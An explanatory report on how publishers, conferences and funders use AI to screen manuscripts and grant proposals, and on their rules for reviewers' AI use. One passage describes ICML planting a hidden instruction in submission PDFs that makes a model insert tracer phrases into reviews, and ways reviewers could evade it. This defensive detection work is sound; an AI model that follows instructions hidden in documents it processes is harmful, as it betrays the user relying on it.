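About half a percent of the reviews reached the 60% mark, though some may have innocent explanations, such as a reviewer reusing standard advice on statistics. The tool would miss a fake review that a language model wrote from scratch, since no earlier report would match it.

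### Tools for journal editors and reviewers

IOP also uses Alchemist Review, the triage tool from Hum. Research Information's *Peer review beyond trust*, which presents IOP's view, says the tool screens submissions for quality, fit and integrity before an editor spends time on them. Reviewers then receive only papers that have passed "a range of human and technical checks". This is the closest documented case of a language model doing routine triage at a publisher. As with any triage tool, its role remains advisory only if editors check its reports before rejecting a paper.

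In November 2026, *Aries Systems and Hum Partner to Bring Manuscript Intelligence into Editorial Workflows* (Lord, 2026) announced that the same tool was available in Editorial Manager, another major submission system. Editorial Manager automatically sends the tool each new or revised manuscript and returns a summary to the editor, with a link to the full assessment.

Some of the tool's findings are easy to confirm, such as retracted references or unlabelled axes. But it also assesses how well a paper fits the journal, based on its novelty, rigour and likely significance and impact. AAAI's respondents thought a different system was worst at similar judgements. The tool assesses readability and structure too, so a well-written paper may make a better first impression than an equally good one in clumsy English. The announcement shows that the product is on sale, but it gives no error rates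 and names no journals that have adopted it.

*Editor AI Console*, from ScholarOne's owner Silverchair, describes the company's software, which reads a journal's aims and scope and then summarises each manuscript's methods, ethical considerations and readiness for publication. Silverchair has been piloting the software with more than 20 publishing partners and planned to release it in stages during 2026.

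Unlike AAAI's committee, editors who use the console can read and rewrite the prompts behind the analysis. This could let a journal build its own editorial values into the tool. A journal that publishes replications, for example, could tell the model not to mark a paper down for lack of novelty. But rewriting the prompt may also change which papers look weak. A test of accuracy under the old prompt would then be weak evidence of accuracy under the new one, and two journals using the same software could screen papers quite differently.

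Springer Nature and Google DeepMind are building an assistant for reviewers rather than editors. They announced it on 26 October 2026 in *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience*. The assistant is meant to help reviewers navigate a manuscript, analyse its text, charts and figures, and notice passages that need closer attention. It uses Google's Gemini models and runs on Springer Nature's private platform so that manuscripts stay within the publisher's systems.

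The two companies call the assistant a prototype under test and have announced no results. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) also describes it as still in development. Because the assistant helps the reviewer, the editor would still receive a report that a person is responsible for. It would mainly influence where reviewers look. If it directs all the reviewers of a paper to the same few passages, they may all miss a problem elsewhere.

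### What ICLR disclosed about screening before review

ICLR has published more about its screening than most conferences. Its accounts of the 2026 cycle describe software that looked for rule-breaking, but no model that judged merit before review. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and desk-rejected 779 of them, or 4%, for violations of procedure or content. Some of the 779 were rejected after a search for made-up references.

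ICLR also ran detectors on every submission and told area chairs which papers contained a high proportion of machine-written text. Extensive undisclosed use of a language model was grounds for desk rejection. But because detectors make mistakes, ICLR (2025) promised to act only if an area chair or a more senior colleague found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Honest authors whose style resembled a model's still had their papers checked more closely for mistakes.

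Its retrospective does not break down the 779 rejections by cause or give the number of flagged papers that people cleared, so outsiders can't calculate how often the detectors or the reference checker were wrong.

In response to the growth in submissions, ICLR set limits on authors for its 2027 conference. Each person may be an author on at most 20 papers, and only one of those may have no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR reports that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, that it desk-rejected a quarter of these, and that it accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers. Those desk rejections alone would be about 5% of all submissions, but the retrospective gives 4% for all desk rejections, so the two figures were probably counted differently.

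A limit based on who the authors are is crude, and ICLR acknowledges that many papers by outsiders were excellent. One advantage it has over screening for merit is that authors know the rule in advance and can choose which paper to submit.

*Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* treats detectors in the same way. The journal has received quite a few machine-written papers, sometimes several in one month from the same person (Reiter, 2026, *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*). It has people check every suspected case, and Reiter calls it bad practice to desk-reject a paper purely because a detector flagged it.

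### Book publishers, literary agents and fiction magazines

There is little public evidence about trade and literary publishing, and most of it concerns detectors of machine-written text, not models that judge whether a manuscript is good. Machine-written submissions became a problem early for fiction magazines. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to all submissions, including those from human writers, for a few weeks because machine-written stories were overwhelming its editors.

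Large book publishers use language models, though apparently for work other than screening manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarises a *WIRED* investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous employees, who described using models to write publicity copy, marketing material and emails to literary agents, often at executives' direction. None of these uses involves choosing what to publish, although an agent may now receive a generated email about a manuscript that a person has read.

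More than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter on 12 November 2026 that commits them to keeping human judgment central when they use AI, according to *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026). This commitment still leaves room for models that advise editors.

Many publishers consider only manuscripts that come through a literary agent, so agents also decide which books those publishers see. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, McKean (2026), an agent, dismisses the rumour that agents put submissions through Pangram, a popular detector of AI-generated text. "We have so many better things to do," McKean writes.

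At least one author has lost her agent because of an AI detector. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes how a British publisher, reportedly part of Penguin Random House, ran her romance novel through Pangram and raised suspicions of AI use. Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses AI detection. The author produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans to show that she had written the book herself, but her agent dropped her anyway. Friedman points out that such documents prove little, because a writer can use AI at any stage of revision.

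People made the decision in this case, as they did at ICLR, but with much less evidence. An area chair can check a flagged paper for references that don't exist. A novel has no references, so an editor has no similar way to confirm the suspicion, and an innocent author can't be sure of disproving it.

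## Systems in use in grant review

Most funders that use AI in assessment use it to find reviewers. This affects who judges an application, but the AI doesn't judge the application itself. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such matching from China, Russia, Canada and Norway, and the case studies in the handbook *Funding by algorithm* include one at the Swiss National Science Foundation.

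The best-documented exception is the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which uses language models to pick out weak proposals and has two people check each one before rejecting it. In 2026 a British cybersecurity network went further and let AI reject half the proposals in a funding call, then promised to assess them all again.

### How the "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals

The foundation runs an annual call for biomedical research led from Spain or Portugal, with three-year grants of up to €500,000 for one organisation or €1 million for a consortium. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and the best in each field go on to interviews. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which excerpts a *Nature* news story, reviewers had complained that the foundation often sent them poor and immature proposals.

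Three models now screen each proposal before the reviewers read it. They are small models built for biomedical text, and they classify documents rather than generate text. The foundation trained them on the full text of proposals from earlier calls and the reviewers' scores, without personal details. Each model assigns a new proposal to one of three classes based on its expected score. In 2023, the bottom class was for expected scores below 5.54 and the top class for those above 6.19.

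The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, 116 met this condition. Requiring only two models to agree would have flagged 160, and requiring only one would have flagged 216. Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from the same data and two of them are versions of the same model.

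Two experts who have served on the foundation's selection committees then look at each proposal, knowing that the models flagged it. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to full review. The developers produced charts to help explain the flags. One compares the models' rating of each section, such as the methodology or work plan, with the average for the call. The other shows how the overall rating changes when a section is left out. The rating is only the estimated probability that the proposal does not belong in the bottom class, so a chart can single out the work plan without showing what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this lack of explanation the system's main limitation.

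The table combines their figures for 2022 and 2023 with those in the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2025 and 2026. The numbers of applications flagged and restored in 2025 come from the *Nature* story and are consistent with the foundation's totals.

| Call | Submitted | Flagged | Restored by experts | Stopped | Sent to full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 460 |
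| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 430 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 638 |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 79 | 721 |

All 546 proposals went to full review in 2022, so that row shows what the system would have done. The 79 for 2026 include one proposal that the applicants withdrew after it was flagged. The foundation funded 34 projects in 2025 and 32 in 2026, so the models' flags account for only about a tenth of all rejections.

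The system also saves only a modest amount of work. Each proposal in full review gets at least three reviewers, so stopping 76 proposals in 2025 saved at least 228 reviews. But the experts made 244 checks, two for each flagged proposal, so the system saves time only because a check is much quicker than a review. Some of the experts in the 2022 trial doubted that it was worth the effort for a programme of this size. The foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' workload helps, and that larger programmes could use the same method.

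### How well people correct the flags

The experts restored 26% of the flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. They did not accept every flag, but these figures don't show whether they restored the right proposals. None of the 30 proposals restored in the trial reached the interviews. One of the 35 restored in 2023 did, but it did not win funding.

The flagged proposals still went through full review, so the trial also allows a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. The system would have stopped one project that the foundation later funded. If the programme funded its usual 5% to 7% of proposals, there were about 30 winners, and the false rejection rate was around 3%. Stopping 86 proposals at random would have lost nearly five winners on average. However, with only one error among about 30 winners, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 17%.

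Two experts had agreed with the models about this project. The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that none of the models had put in the bottom class, and had told the experts it was doing so. Two experts would have rejected one of these, and it too won funding. In normal use that project would have passed the screening, because the experts see only flagged proposals. But the mistake suggests that people who are asked to confirm rejections may find reasons to reject. Both projects differed greatly from what usually succeeds in the call.

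Since 2023, the stopped proposals have had no full review, so the foundation's published results can't show how many good ones it has lost.

The experts worried that knowing about the flag would prejudice them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that people have an incentive to accept an algorithm's recommendation, because they may have to justify overruling it. The team still wants the experts to know about the flag, because otherwise each check would take as much work as an ordinary review, but advises telling them that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is a far worse mistake than sending a weak one to review.

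A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that use technology to tackle social problems, measured this kind of influence. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a global health competition. One group worked without AI help, a second saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with written explanations.

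Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. If the model was stricter than people would have been on their own, its strictness would carry over into the decisions even though people made all of them. Adding an explanation to the advice made screeners follow the model 12 points more often on subjective criteria, which called for personal judgment, but made no significant difference on objective criteria, which they could check against the entry. Experts and volunteers responded in much the same way.

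More agreement with a model is useful only if the model is right, and screeners can't easily check that on subjective criteria. The "la Caixa" Foundation's plans for 2025 included better explanations of its models' flags, according to *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025). Clearer explanations could help the foundation's experts spot a mistaken flag, but could also make it more convincing.

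### What a model learns from past awards

According to the *Nature* story, the foundation trained its models on successful applications. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe a broader training set of proposals from earlier calls, with their scores. The models need this broader set to learn what a low-scoring proposal looks like. Either way, the training data don't include how the funded projects turned out, so the models learn what earlier reviewers liked, which may differ from what made good research.

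A model can learn reviewers' prejudices even when applicants' names are hidden. If past reviewers gave nursing research lower scores than it deserved, a model trained on those scores would associate the field's vocabulary with them and flag new proposals that use it. The experts who check the flags might not notice, since they come from earlier selection committees and may share the prejudice.

Before the trial, the foundation checked its past selections for bias by gender, geography and other factors and found no evidence of it. According to its published results for 2025 and 2026 combined, the screening stage removed 77 of 667 proposals led by women (11.5%) and 75 of 837 led by men (9.0%). A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap was larger in the later expert review, where 10.8% of the remaining proposals led by women reached the interviews, against 15.2%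 of those led by men. Neither gap proves bias, because the applicants may have differed in field or seniority. But the foundation retrains its models every year on the latest scores, so whatever caused the gap in expert review could widen the gap in screening.

Retraining also risks reinforcing mistakes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions to be trained on stopped proposals too, as examples of the bottom class, although no reviewer has scored them. If the models wrongly flagged a proposal and two experts wrongly rejected it, the next version would learn to flag others like it.

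The models are most likely to misjudge unusual proposals. The developers told the experts that the models might flag good work for being too different from earlier projects, and that the experts would have to recognise its value. Yet the foundation asks for new fields and "unconventional approaches to health problems" in the rules of the call.

Human panels have a similar weakness. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a study of AI news systems in a language with few speakers to a study of a widely used English-language system. The English project already has data and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. If panels always choose on that basis, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model trained on their scores would apply the same preference earlier in the process. Applicants'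 use of AI may also favor well-studied subjects, since *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) reports that proposals written with more AI help were more similar to previously funded work.

The scores are also an unreliable guide to the final decision. In 2020, proposals that reached the interviews moved an average of 3.79 places, out of 12, between the reviewers' ranking and the committee's. Shuffling 12 proposals at random would move them an average of 3.97 places. Reviewers' scores may still separate poor proposals from good ones, which is all the foundation uses its models for, but they would be a bad basis for a model meant to choose which proposals to fund.

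### What happens to rejected applicants

In its *Rules for Participation* for 2025, the "la Caixa" Foundation told applicants about the AI stage and promised that experts would check every flag. It allowed no appeal but promised that rejection at this stage would not keep anyone out of future calls. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had argued for allowing appeals because the experts' check is superficial.

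The foundation dropped that promise a year later. Under its *Convocatoria 2026* (2025), the leader and principal investigators of a proposal stopped at this stage may not lead a proposal in the next call, and its *2027 Call* (2026) keeps the ban. A false rejection can now delay a research group by two years instead of one, and in a consortium it affects the principal investigator at every partner organisation.

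The same ban applies to applicants whose proposals score badly in full review. But at least three reviewers have assessed those proposals, while the flagged ones have had two quick checks.

### AI-only rejection in a UKRI-funded call

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person had seen them. Ten days later, after criticism from academics, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

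The call was probably *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* (2026), which CRANE opened in June. It offered grants of about £10,000 to £50,000 for projects of up to nine months. Full expert review can cost a noticeable share of the money on offer when grants are this small, so the wish to automate is understandable. But the projects were due to start between October and December, and the network was only beginning its reassessment in October.

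Using a language model to reject half of the applications is much riskier than using it to reject a tenth. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared six openly available models with reviewers on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, using that model to reject the lowest-rated half would lose about a third of the applications that reviewers placed in their top tenth. Rejecting only the lowest-rated tenth would lose about 4% of that top tenth.

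These figures don't measure CRANE's own tool, and the models in the study are much weaker than today's best. Some of the loss also comes from reviewers disagreeing with one another. Yusuf suggests that model scores might help funders identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The second calculation supports this suggestion better than the first does.

### UKRI's reforms

UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment in September 2026, the same month that the CRANE case became public. One is an initial triage of applications, which UKRI is testing. Its own staff, not an AI system, do the triage and may desk-reject applications. UKRI is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland.

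A separate measure covers AI and starts with a trial on past applications. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, will compare what AI would have concluded with the decisions people made. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI to smooth peer review* describes UKRI's release of data on up to 2,000 proposals to support this kind of research.

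This design puts no applicant at risk, and it lets researchers measure the false rejection rate by counting how many funded applications the AI would have rejected. However, UKRI publishes summaries of the projects it funds, and a model trained on those summaries might recognise the funded projects and look more accurate than it would be on new applications. The comparison also treats the original decisions as correct, so a model would score better by copying the panels' mistakes.

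The other measures include interviews for high-risk awards and, for some government priorities, fewer but larger grants. Larger grants mean fewer competitions to run, but more depends on each one. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) quotes Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, as saying that "bigger isn't always better" in the humanities and social sciences.

### Other ways to handle the overload

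Funders can also reduce the number of applications, find more reviewers or select partly at random. None of these requires a model to judge quality, though each has drawbacks.

UKRI plans to make more use of limits on applications, which it usually sets for each institution. One recent scheme based the limits on the number of research staff, and another allowed each organisation to lead only one application. Limits reduce the funder's work, but universities then have to choose which applications to submit. An evaluation of peer review that UKRI commissioned warned that universities may have less experience of selection and may choose badly. A university could use a language model to choose, and the funder would then never see the applications that the model rejected.

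Funders can also limit individuals, usually by restricting resubmissions. Salmon notes that this is fairly common but can cause great controversy, as it did for the European Research Council earlier in 2026. The "la Caixa" Foundation's ban is a rule of this type, but a model's flag can trigger it.

Distributed peer review asks applicants to review one another's proposals. If each applicant reviews six, each proposal gets six reviews. It is the only one of these methods in which the number of reviewers grows automatically with the number of proposals. UKRI intends to use it more widely after what it calls promising trials at two of its research councils.

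Applicants who review their competitors' proposals may gain by marking them down. Funders can reduce this risk by having applicants review proposals from a group other than their own. They may find it harder to ensure that applicants do the reviewing themselves. James Wilsdon, quoted by Times Higher Education, expects reviewers to use the same AI agents that applicants use to write proposals.

Some funders use lotteries for part of the decision. Since 2022, the British Academy has used one to choose among the small research grant applications that reviewers consider good enough to fund. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate applications of similar quality. With a lottery, panels don't have to make distinctions they can't justify, but reviewers still have to read every application first.

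The case for lotteries gets stronger as scores bunch together. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* argues that scores for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships no longer separate applications reliably, because so few applications now fall below the quality threshold. But if 95% of applicants pass, a lottery among them would include nearly everyone who applied.

Experts in the "la Caixa" trial suggested holding a lottery right after the AI screening, which they thought would be cheaper and fairer. The idea was rejected because about 30% of the proposals that reach reviewers are still immature, and because the foundation relies on interviews to choose the winners. A draw at that stage would fund some weak projects, but it would give unusual proposals the same chance as conventional ones.

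## What publishers, conferences and funders allow

Nearly all published rules on AI in review require reviewers to form their own judgment and forbid them to put a confidential submission into a tool that might keep or reuse it. The rules differ on how much AI help reviewers may use, what they must declare and the penalties for a breach. Most apply to individuals, and few cover screening tools that publishers or funders run themselves.

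### Springer Nature's three levels of risk

Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, updated its AI rules on 10 September 2026. According to its press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, the new rules focus on how somebody used AI and what effect it could have, rather than whether they used it. The summary in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses into three levels, which apply to authors, reviewers and editors.

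Green uses help with wording or organisation without affecting judgment, such as translating a reviewer's comments. Amber uses, such as comparing results with the existing literature or recommending a statistical test, may influence judgment. Springer Nature permits them if a person checks the output and discloses the use. Red uses replace human judgment, conceal what the AI did or breach confidentiality. Delegating peer review to a language model is red and, according to the press release, remains banned.

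The line between amber and red is hard to apply to reviewing, because an amber use may contribute to "reasoning or critique", yet reviewers must not delegate critique to AI. Suppose a reviewer asks a secure model to list a paper's weaknesses, checks each one against the text and discards half. One conscientious reviewer could class this as amber because a person verified the output, and another could class it as red because the model's list guided what the reviewer looked at.

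According to the summary, editors should step in when it is unclear who is accountable and should report breaches to their contact at the publisher, who would follow existing research integrity procedures. The summary lists no specific penalty.

### The rules compared

Elsevier is stricter about the manuscript. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, bar reviewers from uploading any part of a submission to an AI tool, even a private one. Reviewers may use a private tool to improve the language of their report or search for background literature.

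*Science* appears to have relaxed its rule on reviewers' use of AI. In September 2025, *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) listed it among the journals that forbade generative AI in review altogether. By March 2026, its reviewers could use AI to revise their own writing, according to a policy checker from BioRender, which makes scientific illustration software. Hoch heads publication ethics at PLOS, a non-profit publisher that lets reviewers translate or edit their own comments with AI. She also cites a position statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, but only on what authors may do.

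Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires the authors' explicit permission before anyone puts a manuscript into a system that can't guarantee confidentiality.

The large AI conferences are more specific about penalties. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* and the NeurIPS handbook (2026) each set one rule for all reviewers, while ICML had two policies in 2026.

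| Rules | Who is bound | What reviewers may do with a model | What they must disclose | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Authors, reviewers, editors | Get help with wording; get help with analysis if they verify it | Their use of AI | None specified |
| Elsevier | Authors, reviewers, editors | Improve their own report; search background literature | Tool and purpose, except for basic spelling and grammar checks | None specified for reviewers |
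| *Science*, according to BioRender | Reviewers, among others | Revise their own review in a tool that saves no inputs | Any such use | None listed for reviewers |
| ICMJE | Authors, reviewers, editors, publishers | Enter a manuscript only if confidentiality is assured or the authors agree | Tool and purpose | None specified |
| ICLR, current rule | Reviewers and metareviewers | Get limited help with writing | Their original text and their exchanges with the model | Desk rejection of all their papers, or limits on future submissions |
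| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers and chairs | Share submissions only with models the conference has approved | None specified | Desk rejection of their own papers for gross negligence in reviewing |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Reviewers assigned to it | Nothing, apart from incidental use in search and spelling tools | Not applicable | Possible desk rejection of their own papers |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Reviewers assigned to it | Ask about concepts, find related work, polish their review | None specified | Possible desk rejection of their own papers |

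Springer Nature leaves open which tasks a reviewer may give a model. Under Policy B, a reviewer may ask a model to explain a concept in the paper, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors.

ICLR tries to make judgment checkable in another way, by requiring reviewers who let a model generate or edit any of their text to also submit the assessment they wrote themselves. Chairs can compare the two, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. The paper's authors never see the reviewer's own version. A dishonest reviewer could have a model write both versions, which ICLR forbids but would struggle to prove. The rule removes much of the temptation for honest reviewers to let a model judge the paper, because they have to assess it themselves before a model can save them any time.

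### Confidentiality and secure systems

Authors submit unpublished work to a journal in confidence. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may store the text and train on it, including any personal data about patients or other participants. A grant application is at least as sensitive, since it describes work that a competitor could still do first.

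Organisations disagree about how far a secure tool protects a manuscript's confidentiality. Elsevier argues that uploading a manuscript to a private tool still gives it to a third party. Under Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable in a secure or institutionally approved system, depending on the system's data policies. ICML's Policy B allowed any model that does not train on users' inputs and limits how long it keeps them, including a consumer subscription with training switched off. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the program chairs admit that they can't realistically enforce this condition.

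In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with "any LLMs". The 2026 handbook says "any unsanctioned LLMs", which allows a trial of a system that NeurIPS built into its reviewing website. Reviewers and authors both have to consent. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a participating reviewer to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how each one was produced. The system logs every exchange.

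A system run by the publisher, such as the assistant Springer Nature is building with Google DeepMind, keeps manuscripts out of public tools. But Hoch gives three other reasons for restricting AI in review. Assessments may become less rigorous and specific, reviewers may pass off generated text as their own, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, may find it easier to manipulate review. Logging could help with the second problem, but running a model securely doesn't make its assessments more rigorous. Once reviewers have a secure tool, a ban on asking it for a verdict can be justified only by these other risks or by the argument that authors are owed an accountable human judge.

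### How ICML enforced a promise

ICML chose two policies on using language models in peer review because its reviewers were divided. In November 2025 it asked 500 past reviewers about the policies, and 74 replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred to review under a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use a model. About half wanted a ban for reviews of their own papers. These figures are rough because so few reviewers replied.

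Authors could require all their reviewers to work under Policy A. If they did, any author who was also a reviewer had to be willing to follow it too. The conference assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine, so those who then used a model broke a rule they had agreed to and could have declined.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tried to catch reviewers who broke the rules on using language models. They added an instruction to the PDF of every submission, in text that a model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared, the reviewer had probably given the PDF to a model and pasted in the result. A person then checked each flagged review in case the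 reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

The check flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people. The rate must be higher among reviewers who had promised not to use models, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use them. Only 51 of the 506 had used a model for more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted the flagged reviews, removed those 51 people from the reviewer pool, and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

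Reviewers who broke the rule could have their own papers rejected, because ICML expects authors to review in return for being reviewed. Each submission has to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. Most reviewers are unpaid, so the main penalty available to the conference is to reject their own submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that neglect of reviewing duties, including a breach of the policy on models, may lead to desk rejection of all of a reviewer's submissions "regardless of the merit". The chairs applied this more narrowly, rejecting only papers whose nominated reviewer had broken the rule. This affected 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 were not the nominated reviewer for any active submission.

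The penalty deters violations, but it also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. The rejections were not based on the quality of the research, and ICML made no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews. If the conference would otherwise have accepted a quarter of the 497 papers, enforcing the rule meant rejecting about 124 good ones. Area chairs may also have had to replace the deleted reviews, which would have affected other authors.

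The episode shows that ICML could enforce its two-policy scheme only in part, though Baumann and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a scheme is impossible to enforce. ICML could show with near certainty that particular reviewers had broken their promise, but it can't know how many it missed. The instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most models in tests, but it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove it, edit the phrases out of the review or copy only part of the paper into a model. Reviewers who had a model polish their own draft would also escape detection, because the model would never be given the PDF.

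### What funders tell their reviewers

Funders are mostly stricter than journals. The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), an initiative to improve how institutions judge research, brought together over 40 representatives at its funder meetings in March 2026. It reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage and forbid reviewers from entering any part of an application into an AI system.

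The US National Institutes of Health banned generative AI in peer review in June 2023, according to Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI*. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, ruled out generative AI for writing reviews in September 2023, citing confidentiality, and UKRI barred its assessors from using it in September 2024. The DFG may now be softening its position, since DORA names it among funders considering guidance on how reviewers could use AI safely. The European Research Council has told applicants that they remain fully responsible as authors, whatever help they had from people or AI.

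Funders rely largely on trust to make these rules work. They also told DORA that disclosure is becoming harder to define, because AI features are now built into everyday software such as Microsoft Office. A reviewer who accepts a rewritten sentence from a word processor may not realise there is anything to declare.

### Undeclared use and detector error

JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, reminds reviewers of its rules when it invites them and asks about AI use when they submit their reviews. Science Editor (2025) reports that only 0.7% declared any use between July 2023 and March 2025. Some said they had used it to check a study's methodology, and Annette Flanagin of JAMA Network wondered whether they had entered confidential material to do so.

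By contrast, more than half of roughly 1,600 academics surveyed across 111 countries said that they had used AI while reviewing, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, which summarises a *Nature* story. The gap is large enough that many reviewers probably do not declare their use of AI. It is not a direct measure of dishonesty, though, because the survey asked whether people had ever used AI, while JAMA Network asked about one review at a time, and medical reviewers may differ from the rest.

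A detector classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully generated. That share falls between these figures but measures something different, since it excludes reviews that a model only polished. Some of the reviews it counts may have complied with ICLR's policy, which allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content.

How far to trust such a figure depends on the detector's false alarm rate. If the detector caught every generated review but also wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, it would have flagged about 600 human reviews at ICLR, roughly 4% of all the reviews it flagged. These errors would barely change the estimate for the conference as a whole, but they would matter a great deal to the reviewers concerned if chairs punished them on the detector's result alone.

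The same detector's flags would be wrong much more often where generated reviews are rare. If a journal receives 1,000 reviews and 20 are generated, the detector flags those 20 and about 10 human ones, so a third of the flagged reviews are human-written. ICML's hidden phrases avoid most of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, though the method catches only careless users.

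If a venue lets reviewers polish their text with a language model, signs of a model's style don't prove that a reviewer broke the rules. The ICML chairs recognised that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools. Springer Nature warns that some detectors store uploaded text and use it for training, so an editor who runs an unpublished manuscript through one may break the confidentiality rule while trying to enforce another rule.

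### The institution's own screener

Publishers already use AI far more widely than they allow their reviewers to. According to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*, Springer Nature has nearly 60 AI tools for tasks including manuscript screening and editorial evaluation, and they supported more than 1.5 million papers in 2025. Hoch admits that it may seem "paradoxical or even hypocritical" for journals to explore AI for themselves while restricting reviewers. She answers that a journal can control where the data go. This addresses confidentiality but not what a rejected author can do about a mistake.

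An author would need to know that a model had assessed the paper, how to challenge the result, and how often the model is wrong. The rules in the table provide for some disclosure that a model was used, but they include no appeal against its assessment and no duty to publish its error rate.

ICMJE comes closest to requiring notice. It asks editors and publishers, as well as authors and reviewers, to be transparent about AI use at any stage of the editorial process and to name the tool and its purpose. A companion section, ICMJE's *C. Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, adds that journals should make authors aware of their policy on AI in review. A general statement on a website might satisfy this without telling an author whether a model's output had counted against their paper.

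Elsevier publishes a list of its uses of AI, which include matching submissions to a journal's scope and checking whether they are complete. It says it rigorously evaluates its technologies for bias, but gives no results. Under Springer Nature's framework, AI must not determine editors' decisions. An editor who rejected every paper a tool marked as weak would break that rule, but a rejected author would have no obvious way to find out.

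*Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (European Association of Science Editors, 2024) strongly advises journals to monitor compliance with their AI policies and report on it regularly, including any infringements. Such reports would show how often people broke the rules, but not a screener's false rejection rate.

Conferences give authors more say over reviewers' use of language models than journals do. ICML let authors refuse it, and NeurIPS asked for their consent in its trial. Among funders, the "la Caixa" Foundation tells applicants about its AI stage but allows no appeal. Banning reviewers from using AI achieves little by itself. In the CRANE case, UKRI's assessors could not use generative AI, yet a network that UKRI supports let AI reject applications on its own.

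Data protection law could fill part of the gap. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then people can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The organisation must also tell them that it makes such decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

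A submission probably counts as personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, and a manuscript and its assessment seem similar. It is less clear whether a rejection is significant enough. The regulation's own examples are automatic refusals of credit and online recruitment without human involvement. Losing a grant that would pay a researcher's salary is much like being turned down for a job, but a desk rejection from one of several suitable journals is less so.

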